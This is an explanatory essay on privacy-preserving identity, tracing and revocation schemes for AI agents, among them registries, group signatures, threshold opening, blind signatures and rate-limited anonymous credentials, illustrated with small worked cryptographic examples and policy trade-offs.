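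Red Date's earlier work shows how easily people think of further uses for such a link. Red Date Technology's *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024) presents a system for identifying people, which the company developed with a subsidiary of the Ministry of Public Security. According to the slides, businesses won't see customers' personal details, and the government won't see where customers use their keys. The slides also describe a trial in Hong Kong in which a visitor buys financial products anonymously while the tax authority can still trace the returns. Collecting tax is a legitimate purpose, but it involves far more people than investigating fraud does.

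He and his colleagues stress that registering an agent is voluntary under present law, but admit that the pressure to register will grow as more services require proof. If every large shop demanded proof, the studio could in theory refuse to register but would have trouble buying anything. People who fail the face scan can't register at all, and the researchers note that face recognition has made more errors with some groups than with others. If a law made registration compulsory, they say, they would have to reassess whether the system is appropriate.

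### The Center can group agents and switch them off

The Center knows that R-731 registered the agent that buys plywood, another that looks for jobs and a third that books medical appointments, but it doesn't know the developer's name. A shop sees only the agent that visits it. If the Center obtained records from the services these agents use, it could build a detailed profile of the developer, and a single demand to the ministry would reveal the name.

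A different reference number for each agent would prevent this. He and colleagues mention that option but say it would make it harder to trace or revoke all of one person's agents together, and they leave the choice open. The vehicle system suggests that the conflict is less strict than it looks. A vehicle's certificates look unrelated to either linkage authority alone, but the two authorities together can cancel them all after a complaint. A similar arrangement for agents would need another institution beside the Center, and somebody would have to work out how to trace an agent through it.

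The Center can also stop an agent by revoking its credential. Services check a new proof with every call, so the agent's next call to any service that requires a proof will fail. Revoking by reference number stops all of a person's agents, again without revealing the name. This partly makes up for the shop's inability to ban a principal, who can simply register another agent. But if the authorities cut off R-731 because of thirty-one bad orders, the developer's medical agent stops working too.

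He and colleagues call this a pseudonymous kill switch. Only authorised government agencies may formally request a revocation. The Center could technically act alone, but its procedures forbid it. The researchers haven't settled which agencies qualify, whether a blocked person can appeal, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or whether anyone will publish statistics. These questions may matter more to the studio than the rules on tracing, since losing its agents for a month could harm it more than having its name disclosed to a court.

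### When its designers would not use it

He and colleagues expect a critic to combine these points and describe the design as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They don't claim to refute this, but they answer that registration is voluntary, that businesses never learn the name, and that neither agency can identify anyone alone. They also say the design is defensible only where something credible constrains the authority that does the tracing.

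Proponents of this view set three conditions for using escrow, their term for leaving the link with institutions that can disclose it. The agents' actions must have legal consequences. The people behind the agents must have more to fear from companies than from the state. And judges must be able to restrain the tracing authority in practice. If the state is the greater threat, proponents favour credentials that people control themselves. If nobody can show that judicial oversight works, they advise "do not deploy escrow here", however badly companies behave.

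The researchers decline to say whether China meets these conditions, saying that this needs a legal analysis outside their expertise. But they write that the credibility of escrow depends entirely on safeguards such as independent oversight, which they list as reforms still to come. They can show that a state can build the system, but by their own test they haven't yet made the case for using it in China.

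The same test applies across borders. If the studio is in China and the shop is in Germany, a German court can't order either Chinese agency to answer, and countries have no agreement on recognising agent identities. He and colleagues argue that countries with strong legal protections should and will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the requests go through an equivalent legal process. Agents registered under one legal system would then have trouble doing business under another, because a shop has little reason to accept a credential if no court it can turn to can open it.

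## The view that opening should require a cryptographic quorum

Law and policy require the two Chinese agencies to refuse improper demands, but their software doesn't stop them from complying. Some cryptographers want the computation itself to fail unless enough people take part. In their designs, the shop encrypts the studio's identity and stores it with each order, and several openers each hold a share of the decryption key. If the threshold is three out of five, any three openers can reveal who placed an order, but two who pool their shares learn nothing, even under pressure.

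### Group signatures

These designs build on group signatures, which Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Anyone can check that some member of a group signed a message, but only an opener can find out which member. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (2014) applies the idea to Tor. For AI agents, the group would be all the principals that a registry has checked.

*Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) defines the operations and gives the registry's job to an "issuer". The table shows what each operation would involve for the studio.

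| Operation | Who does it | Private key needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | The registry, the opener and the studio, separately | None yet | Each creates a private key and publishes the matching public key |
| Join | The studio and the registry | The studio's own key and the registry's issuing key | The agent gets a group signing key, and the registry adds the studio to its list of members |
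| Sign | The agent | The group signing key | A signed order with the studio's membership encrypted inside it |
| Verify | The shop | None | Confirmation that a member signed this exact order |
| Open | The opener | The opening key | The studio's entry on the list, and a proof that the opener read the signature correctly |
| Judge | A court, or anyone else | None | Confirmation that the proof is valid |

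In a common construction, the agent encrypts its membership with the opener's public key and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted membership is genuine and belongs to whoever signed the order. Without this proof, the studio could encrypt a made-up name, and nobody would notice until the opening. The resulting guarantee, called traceability, is that a member can't produce a signature that the shop accepts but the opener can't trace.

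The agent uses a new random number each time it encrypts, so two orders from the studio look unrelated, and the shop can't count the studio's orders or ban its agent. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) describes a linkable variant, which ties one member's signatures together without naming the member. With it, the shop could see that all thirty-one bad orders came from one customer. But opening any one of them would reveal who placed them all, and who placed every honest order the same customer had signed.

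The registry can't open signatures because it doesn't have the opening key. But a single party holding that key could reveal the principal behind every order in the country, so the next step is to divide it.

### Dividing a key into shares

Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the key is 13, and any two of three openers should be able to use it. All arithmetic is modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 31.

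Someone picks a random number, here 7, as the slope of a line that equals the key, 13, at x = 0: f(x) = 13 + 7x. The first opener receives f(1) = 20 and the second receives f(2) = 27. The third receives 3, the remainder when f(3) = 34 is divided by 31.

The first and third openers can recover the key by finding the line through their two points. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 20 to 3, a change of −17, or 14 modulo 31. The line therefore rises by 7 per step, so the key, its value at x = 0, is 20 − 7 = 13. They can also compute 17 × 20 + 15 × 3 = 385, which is 13 modulo 31. The multipliers 17 and 15 depend on which openers take part, but not on the key.

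By itself, the first opener's share shows only that the line passes through 20 at x = 1. There is one such line for each of the 31 possible keys, so the share doesn't rule out any of them. For a threshold of three, the method uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

### Opening one record without rebuilding the key

In threshold decryption, each opener applies its key share only to the record being traced. If the openers instead combined their shares for the first trace, anyone who saw the resulting key could open every other record.

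The following example uses ElGamal encryption, which relies on the same kind of arithmetic as Tor's key exchange. The public numbers are 7 and the prime 311. The powers of 7 modulo 311 repeat every 31 steps, so the shares from the previous example can serve as exponents.

1. The openers publish the public key 121, which is the remainder when 7¹³ is divided by 311.
2. To encrypt the studio's record number, 208, the agent picks a random number, here 2. It calculates 7² = 49 and 121², which leaves 24. It then multiplies 208 by 24, which leaves 16. The shop stores 49 and 16 with the order.
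3. After a court approves a trace, the first opener raises 49 to the power of its share, 20, and gets 113. The third raises 49 to the power of 3 and gets 91.
4. The court combines the answers with the same multipliers as before. It calculates 113¹⁷ × 91¹⁵, which leaves 24.
5. The court finds the number that leaves 16 when multiplied by 24. The answer is 208, the studio's record.

Nobody calculated the key, 13, and neither opener revealed its share. The 24 is useless for the next order, because the agent will pick a different random number. In this example anyone could find the shares by trial and error, but that isn't feasible with numbers of realistic size.

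The person who drew the line did know the key. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the trustees who guard the keys to electronic elections, describes how to do without such a person. Each trustee picks a secret number and divides it into shares for the others. The key is the sum of these numbers, but nobody adds them up. An opener could still sabotage a trace by sending a wrong answer. *VeilFL* (2026), a design for training AI models with anonymous participants, guards against this by requiring each opener to prove that it used its registered share.

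Openers can also replace their shares without changing the key. If they add 5x to the line, it becomes 13 + 12x and the new shares are 25, 6 and 18. A thief who stole the first opener's old share, 20, and later steals the third opener's new one, 18, will calculate a key of 21 instead of 13. If the openers replace their shares every month and delete the old ones, a thief would have to steal enough shares in the same month. The Chinese system's permanent reference numbers don't offer this protection.

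### From identity escrow to monitored openings

Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank introduced identity escrow in 1998. Governments had been debating whether to keep copies of the keys to people's encrypted messages, and the two cryptographers proposed holding identities in escrow instead. A user proves to a service that an escrow agent could identify them if necessary, and the agent does nothing until then.

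In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed credentials that people can show many times without anyone being able to link the uses, with an option to revoke anonymity. IBM developed this work into idemix. Van Herreweghen's *Designing Anonymous Applications With Accountability Using idemix Anonymous Credentials* presents idemix as a way to make anonymous transactions accountable.

Two papers from 2006 applied similar ideas to anonymous communication. Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined selective traceability, in which only a set of parties named in advance can trace a message's sender. Stefan Köpsell and colleagues proposed revocable anonymity, which lets several parties acting together identify a user of an anonymity service.

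*Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2024) applies the approach to a network based on Tor. The system attaches a threshold-encrypted identity to users' outgoing traffic, and a consortium decides on law enforcement requests. The researchers found little extra delay compared with Tor. The main drawback is storage, since keeping the encrypted identities of a Tor-sized network for two years would take up to 636 terabytes. An agent system would probably need less if agents signed only orders rather than every connection.

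These designs restrict who can open a record, but they don't necessarily show how often records are opened. *Mutual Accountability Layer* (Daza, Haque and colleagues, 2021) separates the power to identify users from the power to monitor identifications. A manager can open records, but every attempt leaves evidence for the monitors. This addresses a weakness of the Chinese design, in which an auditor can't check a complete trace without learning who was traced. The monitors can also be chosen separately from the managers.

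### The Frontdoors protocol

In *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors*, Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026) propose another detailed protocol, designed for national digital identity cards. Most of the researchers work at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The title recalls the American debate on encryption, in which former FBI director James Comey said the agency wanted to use "the front door", with court orders and clear legal guidance (quoted in Preneel, *The ongoing crypto wars*).

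The protocol addresses what the researchers call proof proxy attacks, in which a credential's owner sells proofs to other people. For example, someone with a credential that proves they are over 18 without revealing anything else could sell proofs to teenagers online. Websites couldn't tell, because every proof would look like it came from a new, honest adult. An agent system would have the same problem. A registered developer could sell proofs of a "verified principal" to people who run fraudulent agents, and stronger privacy would lower the developer's risk of being caught.

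Mishra and colleagues would attach a cryptographic forensic trail to each proof. The trail is a fresh encryption of the user's identity, so two trails from the same person look unrelated. Opening one involves three kinds of institution:

1. The police find evidence that someone has misused a credential, and they collect the trails connected with it.
2. They ask a judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause.
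3. The police, the judge and a privacy organisation jointly run a protocol that decrypts only the relevant trails.

The first version of *Towards Accountability for Anonymous Credentials* (Mishra and Burkhart, 2026) allowed for more than one privacy organisation. A privacy organisation's role is to catch abuse by the police and the judge. Mishra and Burkhart write that if the police and the judge collude, the organisation can detect the misuse and block further use. This limits how long abuse can continue, but does not guarantee that the first improper trace is prevented.

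In the February version, the researchers argued that the system could become practical on phones. By August they had built a prototype and found that the trail added 13–16% to the computation a user needs to show a credential. If a proof took 200 milliseconds, the trail would add about 26 to 32 milliseconds, a delay easily short enough for an agent placing an order. The 13–16% figure doesn't include the work of the three institutions, each of which would need secure machines, a way to replace lost keys, and staff who understand the requests.

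The researchers also argue that if anonymous credentials offer no way to deal with misuse, governments may choose systems with weaker privacy. *Overview of Privacy and Unlinkability* (2025), from a project on the Swiss e-ID, supports this worry. It reports that the proposed answer to proof selling in Switzerland was for the government to compare its records with those of the websites, which would let it identify any user. Threshold decryption would be more restrained, but the project warns that it is still "a potential surveillance tool" and that choosing the parties would be difficult. The project also suggests a fixed pseudonym for each user at each service, so that a website can refuse a second account from the same person without learning who they are.

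The protocol is still a prototype. In June the Swiss government postponed the e-ID, the identity system the protocol might join, because advances in AI had created security problems that needed more work. The government expects the supporting infrastructure to start in the first half of 2027, according to eid.admin.ch's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026).

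### How often a quorum of five would fail

Suppose there are five openers, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If any three can open a record, the chance that enough of them are corrupt to do so improperly is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five openers are corrupt. With a single opener, the risk would be 10%.

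The openers must also be available when a court needs them. If each is available 90% of the time, at least three will be available about 99.1% of the time. The table shows the results for other thresholds.

| Openers required | Chance of a wrongful opening | Chance that a proper opening succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
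| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five openers works well both for preventing abuse and for handling proper requests promptly. Requiring all five would make abuse very unlikely, but about four in ten proper requests would have to wait for an absent opener to return. The calculation assumes that every corrupt opener helps with improper traces, but some might instead block proper traces, for example to protect a friend.

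A quorum checks how many openers agree, but not whether they have good reasons. Some designs make the protocol check part of the reason too. Blazy and Mallordy (2025) allow identification only after enough people have reported abuse and an authority has validated the reports. In *VeilFL*, honest openers help to identify a participant only after a set number of separate faults have been linked to the same source. If an agent system required five validated complaints, the shop couldn't have the studio identified over one late delivery. But a single order that did serious harm wouldn't meet the requirement either.

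### When one government appoints every opener

The 0.86% depends on the openers being independent. If one government appoints all five and they are always corrupt or honest together, the chance of a wrongful opening rises back to 10%, and raising the threshold from three to five does not reduce it.

The result is still discouraging in a less extreme case. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the government pressures all five openers at once and they give in. Otherwise, each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. With a threshold of three, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. With a threshold of five, it is still about 5%, compared with 0.001% in the table.

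He and colleagues argue that this would happen in practice because the state would appoint the quorum's members, as it controls both agencies in their own system. They add that ordering two agencies to act at least leaves records at both, whereas a purely cryptographic split may not. *VeilFL*'s security proof doesn't cover a corrupted quorum.

Electronic voting offers some evidence because many systems divide a decryption key among trustees. Benaloh and colleagues reviewed how several systems work in practice and found little real independence among the trustees. In Switzerland, the postal service holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems, but the expert teams running the machines all seem to work under its authority. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees were ordinary citizens, but they used devices and software supplied to them. The election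 administrator then kept the devices in its safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys.

Benaloh and colleagues conclude that trustees often just press the buttons they are told to press, and think it unlikely that anyone would notice if a curious authority asked for extra decryptions. The same could happen with a panel of openers that handles hundreds of requests a month using software from the interior ministry.

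Supporters of a quorum can try to spread the appointments more widely. The Frontdoors protocol includes a privacy organisation for this reason, though a government could still choose a friendly one or cut its funding. Openers in several countries would be harder for one government to control. Chaum took this approach in PrivaTegrity, an anonymous messaging system he proposed in 2016. But with openers in several countries, a legitimate trace of a local fraud would need help from abroad.

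Bryan Ford, one of the Frontdoors researchers, discussed PrivaTegrity on bford.info (2016) and pointed out that Tor also depends on a small trusted group, its directory servers. If every member of a group has to cooperate, one honest member is enough to protect users, even if nobody knows which one it is. With a threshold of three out of five, at least three have to be honest.

*PAPR* replaces appointed openers with a committee selected at random for each user. The system hides the members' identities from the authority, which must post its request to them on a public bulletin board. The authority therefore can't trace anyone secretly or pressure members it can't identify. For the studio, the committee might consist of other registered businesses. Some may have closed by the time a court needs them, and a public request could warn a fraudster to move the money.

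Benaloh and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could also replace election trustees. The hardware would decrypt whatever the administrator asked it to, but it would log every decryption and sign the log for publication. In a tracing system, this wouldn't prevent improper traces, but it would make them hard to hide. People would have to trust the manufacturers, and attackers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware.

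*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* protects users further. In its version of a group signature, the manager chooses which users' messages it can open, and can later prove to everyone else that it couldn't have opened theirs. An honest developer who worried about secret tracing could then get proof that the manager had no way to trace it.

### Protection against false accusation

A dishonest opener might name an innocent studio. If the minimal design's registry did this, the court would have little evidence except the registry's own files. With a group signature, the court can check the name because the opener has to supply a proof with it. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* defines opening soundness to mean that nobody can produce a signature that can be opened to two different members.

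The registry and the openers might also try to forge an order in the studio's name. Non-frameability prevents this. *Building Secure and Anonymous Communication Channel* (2014) defines it to mean that no adversary can produce a valid signature that opens to an honest user. The property holds because the agent's signing key includes a secret that the registry never sees. The studio also signs its application to join with its own key, so the registry can't secretly enrol a fake agent under the studio's name. Backes and colleagues proved a similar property for BackRef, but only against some combinations of corrupt parties.

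As with any signature, these guarantees don't show whether a thief or a hostile web page had taken control of the agent.

### Lost keys

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not count the votes in its election. It had divided the decryption key among three trustees, all of whom were needed to decrypt the result, and one of them irretrievably lost his key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. IACR (2025) lists a second vote, which began on 21 November, five days after the first one closed. In the second vote, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

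If each of three trustees has a 10% chance of losing their key, requiring two keys instead of all three lowers the chance that opening is impossible from 27% to 2.8%. But if each trustee also has a 10% chance of being corrupt, it raises the chance that enough of them are corrupt to misuse the system from 0.1% to 2.8%.

If three of five openers lose their shares, every order encrypted with their key becomes permanently untraceable. Unlike an association's election, which can be held again, a fraud against a shop can't be repeated to produce a new record. Backups reduce this risk but create new opportunities for theft. Benaloh and colleagues also note that the public will probably blame the organiser, not a volunteer, when a key goes missing, which gives the organiser a reason to keep copies of all the keys. If it did, one office would hold everything needed for a trace, even though the openers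 still followed the quorum procedure.

He and his colleagues count key management, replacement and recovery among the main drawbacks of the threshold approach. A national agent system would have to handle all three for years, as staff leave and institutions merge.

### The exceptional-access critique

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson et al.) argues that giving governments a way into encrypted data would make everyone less secure. The paper mainly concerns the contents of messages and devices. An opening key is less dangerous, because it reveals who signed an order but doesn't decrypt the studio's messages or let anyone sign in its name. Many of the paper's objections still apply to it.

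Exceptional access requires someone to keep keys that good practice would delete. Unlike Tor's temporary keys, an opening key has to last as long as a shop might need it. The openers could limit the damage by creating a new key each year and destroying the old one when the period for legal claims ends. After that, even all five openers together could not open the old records.

Another concern is that the keys make an attractive target. A quorum protects them better than a single registry does, because a thief has to break into several institutions between two refreshes of the key shares. But if all the openers use the same software, one flaw could expose every share. Whoever obtains enough shares can open every record encrypted under that key, not just one customer's.

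Abelson and colleagues also warned that complexity leads to mistakes. For example, Benaloh and colleagues found that one of the few published references for creating a shared election key among any number of trustees described an insecure protocol. With three trustees who must all cooperate, two dishonest ones could wait for the honest one's contribution and then choose theirs to produce a key they already knew, and the honest trustee's checks would all succeed. Belenios, a voting system that relied on the reference, was protected from this attack only because it included an extra proof. The flaw is simple to fix, but the protocol had been published with a security proof.

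Allowing tracing at all may also set a precedent for wider use. A quorum can refuse an official who breaks the rules, but, like the two Chinese agencies, honest openers will comply if a new law extends tracing to smaller matters. Mishra and colleagues answer that governments will demand access anyway, and will settle for something worse if they can't get an accountable form of it. This is a political prediction, and not all officials want such access. Preneel lists three former heads of the US National Security Agency or Department of Homeland Security who had publicly opposed key escrow by 2015.

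## The view that agents should be checkable but never traceable

A quorum makes improper openings harder, but the opening key still exists, and a new law can widen the reasons for using it. Some cryptographers would rather have no such key. Their case goes back to Chaum, who argued in *Security without Identification: Card Computers to make Big Brother Obsolete* (1985) that organisations could protect themselves against abuse without learning who their customers are.

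Chaum expected banks, shops and governments to fight fraud by filing each person's records under one identity number, which would let a small group infer how everybody lives. Instead, he wanted each person to use a different pseudonym with each organisation. One agency would check thumbprints and give each person a single "is-a-person" credential, so nobody could open two accounts where the rules allow one. The agency couldn't connect the thumbprints to any pseudonym. People could also transfer a credential from one pseudonym to another. For example, a customer could prove to a shop that their bank considers them creditworthy, and the bank and the shop still couldn't match their records.

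The first of two claims in the modern version of the argument is that most services need to limit agents, not identify them. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that a website under attack from one user of an AI platform often has to block the platform's network address, which also shuts out all the platform's honest users. To avoid that, the site has to be able to restrict the one user, but it doesn't have to know who the user is.

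The second claim is that people will eventually use any power to trace. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's essay about records of people's prompts, argues: "The only durable privacy standard is technical infeasibility." Nobody can disclose data that never existed, but this protects past transactions better than future ones, because a legislature could still order registries to stop issuing untraceable credentials.

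### Blind signatures

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. Chaum compared this to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a blank slip inside, and the bank stamps the outside, which leaves a copy of the stamp on the slip. When a shop deposits the slip, the bank recognises its stamp but can't tell which envelope the slip came from.

Suppose the registry uses RSA, a common signature method, with very small numbers. It publishes n = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33. The registry signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, and raising the signature to the power of 3 gives back the original number.

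1. The studio's agent picks a token number, 5, and a blinding factor, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the registry.
2. The registry checks that the studio is entitled to a token, calculates 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns the 28.
3. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14, the signature on 5.
4. The agent gives the shop 5 and 14. The shop calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

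The division works because the registry has in effect calculated 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves 2.

The registry has seen 7 and 28, and the shop has seen 5 and 14. Suppose the registry obtains the shop's log and finds a second valid token, 2 with the signature 29. This token fits the registry's records as well as 5 does, because a blinding factor of 26 would have turned 2 into the same 7. Chaum observed that for every token and every signing session, exactly one blinding factor connects them. The agent chose its factor at random and told nobody, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the registry find the right match.

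Real systems use much larger numbers, since anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7. Cloudflare tested a 2,048-bit modulus, which has more than 600 digits. Real systems also need padding, a fixed pattern that every token must follow. Without it, a cheat could pick 14 as a signature, cube it modulo 33 to get 5, and have a valid token that the registry never signed. With padding, the resulting number would almost certainly not fit the pattern.

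### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, uses blind signatures to limit how often someone can use a website. An attester vouches for the user, and an issuer signs tokens that the user spends at the website. For AI agents, Cloudflare would make the AI platform the attester. A customer would log in to the platform, which might let it collect 100 tokens an hour. The customer's agent would spend one token per request, and the website would keep a list of spent tokens so that nobody could use one twice.

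Apple's Private Access Tokens have used Privacy Pass since 2022. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) praises their privacy and finds that rate limits work well for websites. But the tokens require the manufacturer to have overall control of the device, so people who use them must accept Apple's rules about which software is acceptable. Agents could face the same problem. If shops accepted only tokens backed by a few large AI platforms, the studio couldn't use an agent that it ran on its own computer.

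Cloudflare identifies three other weaknesses. Issuing 1,000 tokens takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic. An agent can't spend the same token at two shops, because the shops could link the visits, and this makes it hard to set a separate limit for each shop. Nobody can cancel tokens once the agent has them, so if the studio's agent misbehaves with its first token, it can still use the other 99.

### Credentials with a limited number of uses

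Two newer designs replace the batch of tokens with a single credential. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the agent produces its own one-time tokens, up to a fixed number for each shop, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that each token comes from a valid credential. If the limit is five, the agent can place five orders at one shop and five at another, and neither shop can link any of the orders.

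An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) has a hidden balance. When the agent spends credits, it proves that the balance is high enough without revealing it. The shop subtracts the credits spent and issues a new credential for the remainder, which it also doesn't see. The agent must wait for the new credential before making another request, whereas it can use an ARC for several requests at once.

The table scales up Cloudflare's measurements to 1,000 uses.

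| Design | Data exchanged to issue | Issuer's computing time | Shop's computing time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | 512 kB | 2.7 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| ARC | 0.7 kB | 0.001 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| ACT | 0.3 kB | 0.0003 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

The newer designs shift the work from issuing to checking, but even ACT takes the shop less than two milliseconds per order.

Sharing the keys is a bigger obstacle. A shop needs the issuer's secret key to check either kind of credential, and the IETF's specification *ARC Cryptography* (March 2026) still has this restriction. A national registry could hardly give its key to every shop, because any of them could then issue credentials. The designs suit a company that both issues credentials and checks them for many websites, as Cloudflare would. Cloudflare says publicly checkable versions are possible with extra overhead.

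### Cloudflare's plan for agents

Cloudflare would combine the two credentials. On its first visit to a shop, the studio's agent presents an ARC that it can use there only once. In exchange, the shop gives it an ACT with, say, ten credits. An ordinary order might use one credit and a suspicious one four. If the shop is confident that a request is part of an attack, it doesn't issue a new credential. The agent can't start again because it has already used its ARC at that shop, so the shop can ban it without being able to recognise it.

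But the shop has to judge each request when it arrives. If it discovers six weeks later that an order was fraudulent, the agent has already exchanged that credential for new ones, and the shop can't tell which of its current visitors placed the order. The plan therefore works better against excessive traffic than against fraud.

In October 2025 the work was at an early stage, with a demonstration in which an agent redeemed pizza vouchers. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a July draft for the IETF, describes a system with a similar aim. It would let websites tell wanted automated traffic from unwanted without tying a request to a specific sender. The system could complement signed web requests, which identify the platform behind an agent but not the platform's individual users.

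Anonymous credentials are more developed outside the agent field. Orrù, Tulloch and colleagues (2026) built general-purpose software for them and tested it by reimplementing two existing systems. One is Lox, which distributes the addresses of Tor's unlisted entry relays. The other authenticates volunteers at OONI, a project that measures internet censorship.

### The Ethereum proposal for agent credentials

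A team at the Ethereum Foundation has written a proposal specifically for AI agents, *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026). It responds to ERC-8004, a draft standard for listing agents and their reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 permanently records the client's address and the agent's identifier with every piece of feedback. A competitor could read these records to find out which agents a trading firm uses, how often, and how well they perform.

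With ACTA, the studio's agent would deal with a shop as follows:

1. An issuer, such as an audit firm, gives the agent a signed credential containing its audit score and the operator's jurisdiction. The agent puts a scrambled fingerprint of the credential on the blockchain.
2. The shop publishes a rule, such as "audit score of at least 80 and operator not in a sanctioned country", and sends the agent a fresh random number.
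3. The agent returns a zero-knowledge proof that its credential satisfies the rule.
4. The blockchain records which rule the agent satisfied, an expiry time and a nullifier. The nullifier is a number calculated from the agent's secret, the shop's address and the random number.

Two shops receive unrelated nullifiers from the same agent, so they can't use them to identify shared customers. The nullifier also stops anyone from using a proof twice. Because the random number is new for each session, the agent produces a different nullifier each time it visits the same shop. The shop therefore can't recognise an agent that previously cheated it, and the post leaves revocation out of scope.

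The post also admits that "a malicious agent operating anonymously has no accountability mechanism". It asks whether ACTA should offer a threshold committee that could reveal an agent after proven abuse, which would bring back the opener this view is meant to avoid. It also suggests another use, in which an agent proves that a real human is accountable for its actions without disclosing who. The shop would then know that a responsible person exists but couldn't find them.

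ACTA's anonymity also has limits. According to the post, conditions in a shop's rule that are harmless on their own may together identify one agent. If there are only a few issuers, their records of who received credentials could also expose people.

### Proofs from existing credentials

ARC and ACT need an issuer that has adopted the new cryptography, and most governments haven't. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026), a survey of anonymous credentials for identity wallets, finds that current wallet proposals still use classic signatures. Another approach keeps the ordinary credential unchanged and has the holder's device prove facts about it in zero knowledge.

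*OpenAC* (Eagen, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, on which ACTA builds. OpenAC does some of the work once per credential, then produces a fresh proof for each request. The paper reports best-in-class proving times on mobile devices, but its summary gives no figures. OpenAC's documentation lists revocation as not yet implemented.

Microsoft's system, Vega, proved someone's age from a standard mobile driving licence in 92 milliseconds (Kaviani and Setty, 2026). The proof was 108 kilobytes and took 23 milliseconds to check. These times are from a machine with 16 virtual processors, but four threads were almost as fast, taking 105 milliseconds to prove and 25 to check. Longfellow, an earlier system that also needs no trusted setup (a preliminary step in which users have to trust at least one participant), took 5.4 times as long to produce a proof. Vega's proof is about 375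 times the size of an ARC token because Vega works with licences that governments already issue.

Vega also requires the holder's device to sign a random number from the service with a key that never leaves the device's secure hardware. Microsoft's *Vega* explains that an agent could therefore carry a proof that its principal is over 18 without holding the licence. A thief with a copy of the licence couldn't produce proofs, but a willing owner still could.

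The trade in proofs, which Mishra and colleagues wanted to deter with tracing, remains a problem. Without tracing, a usage limit can at least make the trade less profitable. If each principal gets five orders per shop, a seller has only five to sell there. Vega's proofs alone can't enforce such a limit, since a shop can't tell whether two of them came from the same person.

### Banning an agent after the fraud comes to light

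In 2007, researchers at Dartmouth College designed Nymble for websites that blocked every Tor user because of a few vandals. It let a website ban an individual user after discovering misbehaviour. Each user received a series of tickets for each website. If a user misbehaved, the website sent the ticket to a manager, who returned a seed for recognising that user's later tickets. The user's earlier visits stayed unlinkable, much as a car's earlier activity does when the American vehicle system revokes the car. But bans lasted only for a fixed period, such as a day, and two managers could identify the user by pooling their records.

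*Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, published the same year by Patrick Tsang and colleagues, removed the managers. A simplified version uses small numbers and keeps only remainders after division by 23. Suppose the studio's agent has the secret number 3, tied to its credential. At each visit, it raises a random base to the power of its secret. On the first visit the base is 2, and 2³ = 8, so the shop stores 2 and 8 with the order. On the second the base is 3, and 3³ = 27 leaves a remainder of 4, so the shop stores 3 and 4. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly tell that the two pairs share a secret.

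Six weeks later the shop finds out the first order was fraudulent and puts the pair 2 and 8 on its ban list. From then on, every visitor has to prove in zero knowledge that their secret doesn't turn 2 into 8. An agent with the secret 4 can prove this, because 2⁴ is 16. The studio's agent can't, so the shop turns it away without learning who it is or which other orders it placed.

The work grows with the length of the list, because each visitor needs a proof for every entry. A 2008 successor, PEREA, has the agent prove only that its most recent tickets aren't on the list. If the proof covers the last 30 tickets and the studio orders five times a week, the shop has six weeks to report a fraud before the proof no longer covers that ticket.

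The ban also depends on the registry giving each principal only one secret. If the two developers claimed to have lost theirs and received a new one, they would escape every ban, and the registry couldn't know they had been banned. Chaum's answer to lost devices was to restore the old secrets from a backup, which would keep the bans in force.

Chaum also described a way for one shop's complaint to count at others. When the studio buys on credit, its agent gives the shop a numbered slot in its credential, and the shop signs the slot once the studio has paid. Before the next purchase on credit, the agent proves that all of its slots are signed, without showing which shops signed them, so an unpaid debt blocks credit everywhere. Chaum wanted a "cooling-off" period before a missing signature took effect, so people could resolve mistakes first.

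### Deposits that the agent can lose

A ban doesn't return the shop's money, but a deposit might. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose anonymous deposits for people who pay to use AI models. A user might deposit $100 and make 500 queries. The provider knows that somebody has paid for each query but can't connect it to the depositor or to other queries.

Each query uses a numbered ticket, and a user who uses the same ticket for two different queries loses the deposit. Each ticket has a line like the one used to divide an opening key, except that its value at x = 0 is the user's own secret key. A query reveals one point on that line. A different query with the same ticket reveals a second point, and anyone with both points can calculate the key and use it to claim the deposit.

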